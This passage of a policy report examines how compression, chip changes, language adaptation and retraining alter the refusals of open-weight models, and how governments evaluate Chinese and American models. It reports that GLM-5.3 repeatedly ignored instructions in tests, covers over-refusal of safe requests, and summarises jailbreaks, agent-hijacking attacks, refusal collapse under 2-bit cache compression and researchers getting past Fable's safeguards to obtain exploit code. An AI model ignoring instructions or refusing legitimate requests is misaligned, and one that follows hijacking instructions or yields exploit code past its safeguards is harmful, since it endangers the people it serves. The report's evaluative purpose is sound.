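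This result for Llama 3.2 3B appears to contradict Kadadekar's finding that AWQ and GPTQ copies of the model refused over 20 points less often. But Kadadekar tested different compression formats and used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. Kaya's further experiments suggest that the format matters. Random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, had almost no effect on average, so the direction of the shift depended on the particular errors each format introduced. A safety test of one 4-bit copy is therefore poor evidence about another 4-bit copy of the same model.

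The two studies agree that 8-bit copies and copies in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, are safer choices. Neither found a large change in refusals with these formats, although Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of checks.

Averages across several models can hide most of the effect of compression. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models wrongly refuse safe requests. The average rate was 18.6 percent before compression and 19.1 percent at 4 bits, but one small Qwen model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), for which people labelled 4,268 answers, also found that the effects varied by model. Needless refusals matter to the health ministry too, because a patient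 with a real question may get no answer.

An operator can also compress a model's working memory, which holds the conversation so far, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful requests. With compression to 8 or 4 bits, an older DeepSeek model and Google's Gemma 2 refused about as often as before. At 2 bits, DeepSeek's refusal rate fell from 51.9 to 16.6 percent and Gemma's from 72.8 to 13.4 percent. An inspector who compared the ministry's model file with the original would find no difference, because the compression is set in the software that runs the model.

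Some compression results from the choice of chip. The Ascend 910C, which Malaysia considered for its sovereign project, does not directly support FP8, the 8-bit number format in which DeepSeek trained R1 and V3. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains how engineers convert the models to another 8-bit format, INT8. A ministry that put R1 on these chips would therefore be running altered weights even if it was not trying to save memory.

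Converting R1 to INT8 seems to preserve its abilities. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the INT8 version performed about as well as DeepSeek's own hosted version on 16 tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and similar skills, none of which tested safety. Kaya's 8-bit results make it plausible that the model's refusals also survived, but those results come from far smaller models and a different conversion.

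Work on heavier compression for Ascend chips has also focused on accuracy. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs*, found that 8-bit versions of two openPangu models lost almost no accuracy on 18 tasks, while 4-bit compression noticeably reduced the smaller one's accuracy. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that 4-bit versions of smaller models derived from R1 generally lost less than 4.5 percent of their accuracy. Engineers can use these results to choose a format, but given what Kadadekar found, a ministry can learn little from them about whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

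### Moving to other hardware

The same weights can produce different outputs on different chips, because the chips round numbers and order their calculations differently. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) built more than 100,000 test models from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them with identical inputs on five kinds of chip, using Nvidia's H200 as the standard. Outputs from AMD and Intel chips agreed with Nvidia's in more than 99 percent of cases, while those from Huawei's Ascend 910B agreed in 95 percent. The Ascend chip also supported 17 percent fewer of the basic operations that models use, so engineers often have to change a model's code before it will run.

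The test used artificial models and compared numbers rather than sentences, so the result does not mean that a chatbot on Ascend gets five percent of its answers wrong.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It compares the decisions language models made about drone flights when run on a Mac and on a small onboard computer. With the same model file and prompt, the two machines had similar overall scores but gave different answers to some questions. When the researchers repeated a sample of these questions, each machine's answers were consistent but still differed from the other's, so the differences were not random.

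Neither study measured refusals. In one of Kaya's tests, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the 8-bit copies, while the overall rate of harmful answers barely moved. This suggests that a change of chip may also alter which requests a model refuses without making it much more or less safe on average. That would matter most to an operator that relies on a fixed list of test questions, since a model could pass the test on the developer's Nvidia machines and fail some of the same questions on Ascend.

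### A new language

Developers have much more safety training material in English and Chinese than in most other languages. In 2023, several research groups found that leading models, including GPT-4, were more likely to help with harmful requests in languages with little training text.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) confirmed that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training text, while they still answered harmless ones. The models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones even where refusals were rare, which counts against the explanation earlier researchers had often given, that models understood these languages poorly. Cao and colleagues found a very similar pattern after fine-tuning.

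DeepSeek's own results are more encouraging. The company translated its safety questions into 50 commonly used languages and awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, R1 earned 74.2 percent of the possible points. Its Chinese and English answers earn about 73.7 percent under the same scoring, so on average R1 did no worse across the 50 languages. R1 also scored at least 60 percent in every language, while GPT-4o fell below that level, DeepSeek's threshold for high risk, in two.

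An average over commonly used languages is of little use to a country whose language is not among them. The questions were also translated from Chinese. They could show whether R1 refuses an Indonesian-language request for drugs, but would probably not cover a local insult, a scam particular to Jakarta or a dangerous folk remedy.

Safety training can also reduce a model's usefulness more in some languages than in others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) finds that part of this loss comes from refusing harmless requests and part from poorer answers, which a count of refusals would miss. A health assistant could therefore be both less safe and less helpful in the national language than in English.

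### What SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI tested

National-language projects combine several of these changes. The best documented is SEA-LION, which AI Singapore runs with government funding. In November 2025 the project moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports. The new version started from Qwen3-32B and received further training on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*.

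Both announcements stressed that the model ranked first in its size class on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The safety part of SEA-HELM was small at first. *SEA-HELM* (2025) describes a single safety task, detecting toxic text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino.

*Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's model based on the newer Qwen3.6, covers seven regional languages: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. In documentation updated in May 2026, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that nobody tested how well it withstands adversarial prompts, and tells users to do their own safety training.

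Despite the warning, the model may well still refuse some requests, because Alibaba trained Qwen to do so before AI Singapore adapted it. The documentation does not measure how much of that training survives. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT-4BIT*, which documents a 4-bit copy of its earlier Qwen-based model, repeats the warning.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), published in September, after the move to Qwen, describes models based on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3, so the underlying safety training may now be Chinese or American, depending on the version.

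AI Singapore has meanwhile expanded its safety testing. SEA-HELM now includes SEA-SafeguardBench, which tests whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate requests and answers. *SEA-LION-v4.8* lists safety among eight kinds of ability it evaluates across the same seven languages. This is an improvement on toxicity detection in four languages. But it tests whether a model recognises harm, and models seem able to recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Someone still has to test whether the health assistant refuses dangerous requests in Malay by sending it such requests.

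The documentation for the Gemma-based version of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI also warns that the developers had not aligned the model for safety. The published tests covered Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, and mostly measured general language ability.

To their credit, both projects are open about this. But Alibaba or Google tested only the original model, the national project passed responsibility for the adapted one to its users, and the ministry may have assumed that somebody had already dealt with safety. These documents do not require any of them to measure how much of the original model's refusal behavior remains after adaptation.

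### Safeguards that adaptation adds

A country can also add protection that the original model lacked. AI Singapore has built a family of guard models, which check conversations rather than take part in them. It made one of these by training a small Qwen-based SEA-LION model on a million examples, according to its *Model Card for Qwen-SEA-Guard-4B-2602*. The guard model labels both users' requests and an assistant's answers as safe or unsafe, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, according to *Qwen-SEA-Guard-4B-2602* (2025) from the hosting company Featherless.

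The health ministry could run SEA-Guard alongside its assistant, much as DeepSeek runs V3 alongside R1. SEA-Guard would work with an American or a Chinese assistant, and at 4 billion parameters it would cost little to run. It would replace some of the safeguards that are not included when a ministry downloads a model. It would help less with medical errors, since a general filter may not flag a polite answer that recommends the wrong dose. The ministry would also need to test the guard in its own language, particularly if the local firm compressed the guard.

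Further training can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce the toxicity of a Llama-based version of SEA-LION in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The researchers trained the model on 25,000 examples, half of them unsafe, then tested it on another 25,000 prompts, counting needless refusals as well as toxic answers. Their best method cut toxicity by 99 percent. That result covers one kind of harm in one language, and it required a purpose-built dataset that most ministries do not have.

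Chinese researchers have similarly safety-tuned the R1 family, making the models 10.72 percent more accurate at identifying risky content in Chinese. Firms that only want to preserve a model's existing safeguards while adapting it also have options. The method proposed in *RefusalGuard* kept refusal rates high during training on maths, medical questions and general instructions, but performance on those tasks was slightly worse.

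A ministry may want to remove some of a model's refusals. Chinese developers train their models to avoid political questions that are sensitive in China, and this censorship comes with the weights, as other refusals do. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer such questions. Perplexity reported that the retraining had not weakened the model's mathematics or reasoning.

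Retraining is useful to a hedging state, which can then use a Chinese model without accepting Beijing's view of Taiwan. But it teaches the model to answer questions it used to refuse, and this could weaken refusals that the ministry wants to keep. Whoever retrains the model should test those refusals as well as its reasoning.

Ministries should also test the final copy of a model. Researchers at Northeastern University later found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision, but that a compressed copy again refused some questions in line with the Chinese government's position. A ministry that checked for censorship before compressing the model would have missed those refusals.

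## Safety evaluations: who tested which system, and for whom

A ministry that cannot test its own copy of a model will probably look for someone else's results. Governments, developers and private firms have published many, including detailed reports on several leading Chinese models. But each result applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions, and changing the conditions can change the result a great deal.

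### What a test result describes

In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The test used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to write code that exploits each vulnerability. A scoring tool then runs the code and awards up to 16 points, with full marks if the code can make the target run any code the attacker chooses.

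GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the new model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, it averaged 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

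The institute tested the same model, GLM-5.3, in both runs. If it had stopped after the first, readers might have concluded that the model was nearly harmless.

Other testers have used the same benchmark with different tools and numbers of attempts. According to the model documentation *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and combined the results of three runs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models, counted the best of three attempts. The table converts the scores to percentages of the maximum.

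| Model | Tester | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, first run | 17.5% | One attempt per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, second run | 21.0% | One attempt, revised settings |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4% | 8-bit copy on CAISI's own servers |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, first run | 3.8% | One attempt per task |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, second run | 52.1% | One attempt, revised settings |
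| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | About 54% | Claude Code, three runs combined |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About 61% | Best of three attempts |

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know at least the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were running, the language of the prompts, the tools the model could use, and how many attempts it had. A foreign ministry's system will usually differ from the tested one in several of these respects.

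### Which findings carry over to another country

Evidence that a model can do something dangerous carries over best, because the ability is in the weights. An attacker who downloads them can work in English, choose the best tools and try as often as the budget allows, without using the ministry's adapted copy. GLM-5.3 could therefore help somebody attack a hospital even if the health ministry never uses it.

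Japan's institute treats its result as information for defenders. It suggests that organisations check whether they use the affected product, then consider AI test results when deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. It has not yet tested whether this would improve their decisions. The institute also warns against reading too much into the scores, because V8 ran alone in the test, without the other protections of a real browser, and the model may have seen the vulnerabilities discussed in its training data.

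Failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence than finding one. The institute's first run shows why, and users of an open-weight model can change its tools and instructions in ways no tester tried. Such findings also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the institute reported that advanced skill at writing exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 was already available, and its own test four weeks later gave a very different result.

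Refusal rates carry over less reliably than abilities, even between two kinds of request in the same language. In tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given to carry out as an agent. The hacking requests stated a harmful purpose, while the ExploitBench tasks looked more like ordinary technical work. A ministry that read only about the hacking requests would overestimate the model's safeguards.

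CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them without extra filters, as a ministry might. It notes that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Results also vary with the language of the test. When CAISI measured how far Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government narratives, the model scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An Egyptian ministry worried about censorship would have learned little from the Chinese-language figure, and a Malaysian ministry could not be sure which figure to use.

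In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in a document or e-mail that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. GLM-5.2 withstood all the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried in a simulated office with e-mail, a calendar and documents. That is encouraging for a health assistant that reads patients' letters, but the assistant would have other tools and work in another language, and an attacker could design new attacks. Against new attacks that CAISI generated automatically, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

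None of these tests covers whether the assistant states the right dose of a medicine in Malay. A foreign government has little reason to test that, and a developer may not know the assistant exists. The finished application therefore has to be tested locally for the task it will perform.

### What developers publish before release

When the leading American developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes their safety tests and the results. Many also have a safety framework, which sets out the tests and protections they intend to use as models become more capable. At least twelve companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that they could not rule out some new models helping people make biological weapons, and had strengthened their protections.

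A ministry in any country can read these documents, but a system card for a hosted model gives little information about what would happen if someone ran the weights elsewhere.

Chinese developers have made some similar commitments. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that other Chinese developers could adopt to manage the most severe risks.

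Chinese companies have been uneven in what they publish about particular models. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported results for coding but, as CAISI noted, none for hacking, agent security or safeguards. Two months later, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It also published its own ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3 and the settings it used.

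The reporters Baptista and Chen quote a researcher who believed no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, a rule it could hardly enforce on downloaded copies.

In October the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The model had also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two-week delay may have improved some safeguards, but it did not remove the model's ability to attack networks.

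DeepSeek published its detailed safety figures for R1 eight months after releasing the model, too late to inform ministries that adopted it during the initial enthusiasm.

Grades from an outside group suggest that a company's nationality does not fully explain what it discloses. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, and Google DeepMind got C. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, got grades around D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The grades cover more than disclosure, and they predate GLM-5.3. Still, a hedging state cannot assume that an American model comes with good safety documents.

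Even in a full system card, the developer is reporting on itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders often cannot tell the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They also note that most outside assessments use only public products and information. Testers who get deeper access usually get it under private contracts, and the developer can influence what they examine and when they publish.

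### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its release. Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, so the testers presumably used a hosted version. They say K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, all about hacking.

On ExploitBench, the first test, K3 captured 32 percent of the available points, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

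The second test was an attack on a simulated company network with about twenty machines. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the following results:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

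K3's one success took place in an easy setting. The testers gave it initial access to a network that deliberately included a path for an attacker to follow and had no defenders. They didn't penalize K3 for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. Many clinics and local government offices might have similar systems.

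The testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop its attacks or its attempts to write exploits. This does not show how K3 responds to questions about weapons or self-harm, and the testers did not publish a refusal rate for it.

The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. The gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is therefore a gap in ability, and a criminal might get more practical help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request. A newspaper reader could easily take "well behind US rivals" to mean that K3 was the safer choice.

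Woodward and Rogoyski add that K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, which makes it less certain than the ratings of models that went through more tests. UK AISI said it would test K3 more fully once the weights were released. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released them under a custom licence.

### DeepSeek, and whether an American evaluator is neutral

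CAISI published its first major report on Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek behind on performance, cost and security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

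The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's hosted service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. In the company's own tests, DeepSeek's filter stopped most jailbreaks. The 94 percent figure is therefore relevant to a ministry that downloads the model and adds no safeguards, but it probably doesn't show how a filtered service would perform. The gap between DeepSeek and the American models may also be partly due to filters that DeepSeek's weights lacked.

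The report also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced it as a comparison of American AI with "adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of his department, which also runs the programme for exporting American AI packages. A Malaysian or Egyptian official therefore has good reason to question whether the department should be evaluating Chinese models.

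The bias could lie in the choice of what to test as much as in the measurements. The White House instructed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for foreign influence in them. CAISI found that DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, but the published findings include no similar count for the American government's narratives, which an importing state might also care about.

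Chinese tests have their own political slant. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) reports that Chinese developers use benchmarks drawn partly from official exam papers, including a mock civil service exam from Hebei province. DeepSeek and Qwen have been tested on such benchmarks, but Meta's Llama models have not. A good score may show that a model suits Chinese requirements without showing that it suits Brazil's.

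CAISI's later work partly answers the objection. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which the model did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing, with models in place of students. It estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's reported scale, each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight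 months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with models only two months old.

Choosing benchmarks in advance does not prove the selection is fair, but CAISI has also published results that help Chinese companies. It found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was fairly close to those from Z.ai and Japan's institute. Japan is an American ally, so its institute is not perfectly neutral either, but Z.ai has no evident reason to favour Washington.

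British results broadly agree but are narrower in scope. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and warns against applying this estimate to other abilities. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute also found that safeguards hardly hindered its testing. V4 occasionally refused a task, but complied when the testers asked a few more times.

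The measurements of ability therefore deserve a good deal of trust, even from a state that ignores Lutnick's conclusions. CAISI's findings on safeguards and hijacking are harder to check because they rest largely on private test questions. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training their models to pass, but it also means an importing state has to trust CAISI's results. These findings also apply least well to foreign deployments, so a state that doubts CAISI has a second reason to run such tests itself.

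### Testing capacity in importing states

Running a benchmark can be inexpensive. Japan's institute estimated the usage charges for its full GLM-5.3 run at $679, and the recorded running time was about 74 hours. The main expense is employing people who can notice when a result looks wrong and work out why.

Among hedging states, Singapore has probably gone furthest in safety evaluation. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. It has also tried testing finished applications, in a 2025 pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI, some of them in health care, with 16 specialist testing firms. This is much closer to what the health ministry needs than a hacking benchmark, because the testers looked at the product people would use.

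Singapore's institute also led the main attempt to test safeguards across languages, working with members of an international network of government institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's second joint exercise, published in June 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

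The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. An AI model graded the answers, and the people who reviewed its grades sometimes disagreed with them. Literal translations of the prompts sometimes lost the cultural context that made a request harmful. A ministry that machine-translates an English test and uses another model to grade the answers could therefore get a bad result for a safe model or a good result for an unsafe one.

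A third exercise, which Japan AISI lists among the network's publications, tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods and did not certify any product. But they gave Singapore and Kenya experience testing alongside richer countries. Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not among the network's founding members.

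Malaysia and Indonesia belong to the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Southeast Asian leaders declared in October 2025, when Malaysia chaired ASEAN. The declaration did not by itself provide a laboratory, a testing budget or a right to examine models. The network would become useful to the health ministry if it ran tests that its members could share, and the Malay prompts from the international exercise would be an obvious place to start. Indonesia and Malaysia could also divide the work on their closely related languages.

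### Access to closed models

Needing a supplier's permission is one obstacle to testing closed American models. Another is that an ordinary account gives an institute access only to the product with its filters on. If the model refuses a request, the institute can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped it.

CAISI and UK AISI get more access. Developers gave them versions of American models with the filters disabled, and NIST records that the two institutes have tested models together before release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.6 percent on ExploitBench when Japan's institute tested it, and 38.1 percent when CAISI tested it with the filters off. If the Japanese testers used the ordinary version, the filters could explain part of the gap, though the test settings also differed.

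Anthropic's foreign customers lost even ordinary access in June 2026, and a foreign testing institute would have had no stronger claim to it. A state comparing American and Chinese models therefore has less access to the American ones. It may have a long list of known faults in the Chinese model but only the developer's system card for the American one, which could make the American model look safer than it is.

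### Has an evaluation decided a purchase?

The United States has begun to link testing to government purchases. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits as part of procurement, with stronger requirements in areas such as health and defence.

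Public accounts of the purchases in Malaysia and Egypt do not mention a safety evaluation that a supplier had to pass. They describe other priorities. Malaysia wanted control over its data, and Huawei offered Egypt fast delivery. Most of the contract terms are unpublished, so such a requirement may exist, but there is no public evidence yet that a hedging state has chosen or rejected a model because of a safety evaluation.

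AI Singapore advertised its Qwen-based model by citing its first place on a regional benchmark, so test results do seem to matter to public buyers in the region, though the benchmark mostly measured language ability. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 until the company dealt with problems in its handling of personal data. The government made access depend on an official assessment, but the assessment covered privacy rather than what the model might help people do.

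A ministry could start by using its tender to require the bidder to test the exact file it will install, in the national language and with the planned filters, and to hand over the full results. The contract could give those results an expiry date, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A small ministry might not be able to judge the results alone, but it could pay a university or a neighbouring country's institute to repeat a sample of the tests before signing.

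## Whose law reaches the deployment

A ministry can require tests in a tender if it thinks to do so, but the supplier will comply only if it wants the ministry's business. A law could impose the same duty on every supplier. The law might come from the supplier's home state, another large market where the supplier sells, or the importing state.

### What California, New York, the EU and China require

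California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they look for catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

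The developer chooses the tests. It breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no score that a model has to reach. Harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, and the model helped with a weapon, committed something like a serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A health assistant that recommended wrong doses to patients across Indonesia would probably fall outside this definition.

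SB 53 has no clause limiting it to users or harm in California. Someone in Jakarta can read the published assessments, check whether the developer lists Indonesian as a supported language, and write to the developer, which must offer a means of contact. But only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its disclosure duties closely follow California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires large developers to register with a state office and pay towards its costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill creates no private right to sue.

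New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the act from the constitutional objection that it regulates commerce outside New York. The limit will exclude few leading American models, since nearly all of them have users in New York. The final act also leaves out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. This gap matters more for hedging states, because a ministry with modest hardware is likely to run a distilled model.

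Neither state exempts Chinese developers. But to penalise a Chinese developer, the attorney general would have to show that it met the thresholds for computing power and revenue, then collect the penalty from a company that may own nothing in the United States.

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this can include putting weights on a public platform for download. Developers must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties but not from the systemic-risk duties. Since August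 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This makes the EU the most likely of the four to require safety tests of a Chinese open-weight model that ends up in Jakarta. The weights are the same, so European pressure on Alibaba could improve the copy that an Indonesian ministry downloads. But the Indonesian government would have no right to see the detailed documentation that the Commission would receive.

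Even inside the EU, most local adaptation would not require new model tests. The guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore trained its Qwen-based model on a little over 100 billion, roughly 0.3 percent as many and far below the threshold. Training of this sort can still change what a model refuses.

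China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and unreliable medical information. At least 90 percent of a sample of answers must be acceptable.

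Chinese law therefore requires fairly specific testing, but for a different deployment from the importing state's. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not their test results. They also assess the service as a whole, including its filters, while a foreign ministry may take only the model weights, without those filters.

| Law | Where it applies | Main safety duties apart from reporting | What a user in Jakarta gains |
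|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with no territorial clause | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk assessments | Documents to read and a way to contact the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Much the same, plus registration | The same documents, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models placed on the EU market | Documentation; evaluation and risk reduction for systemic-risk models | Possibly a better-tested model, but no right to the full results |
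| China, Interim Measures | Services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for many services | No legal right; some trained-in refusals |

None of these laws lets the Jakarta user demand a test, see an unpublished result or claim compensation under the law itself.

### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

Those laws mostly work through documents. An American order of June 2026 took effect abroad within hours.

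Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive told the government about the findings, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

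The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the government's letter gave no details.

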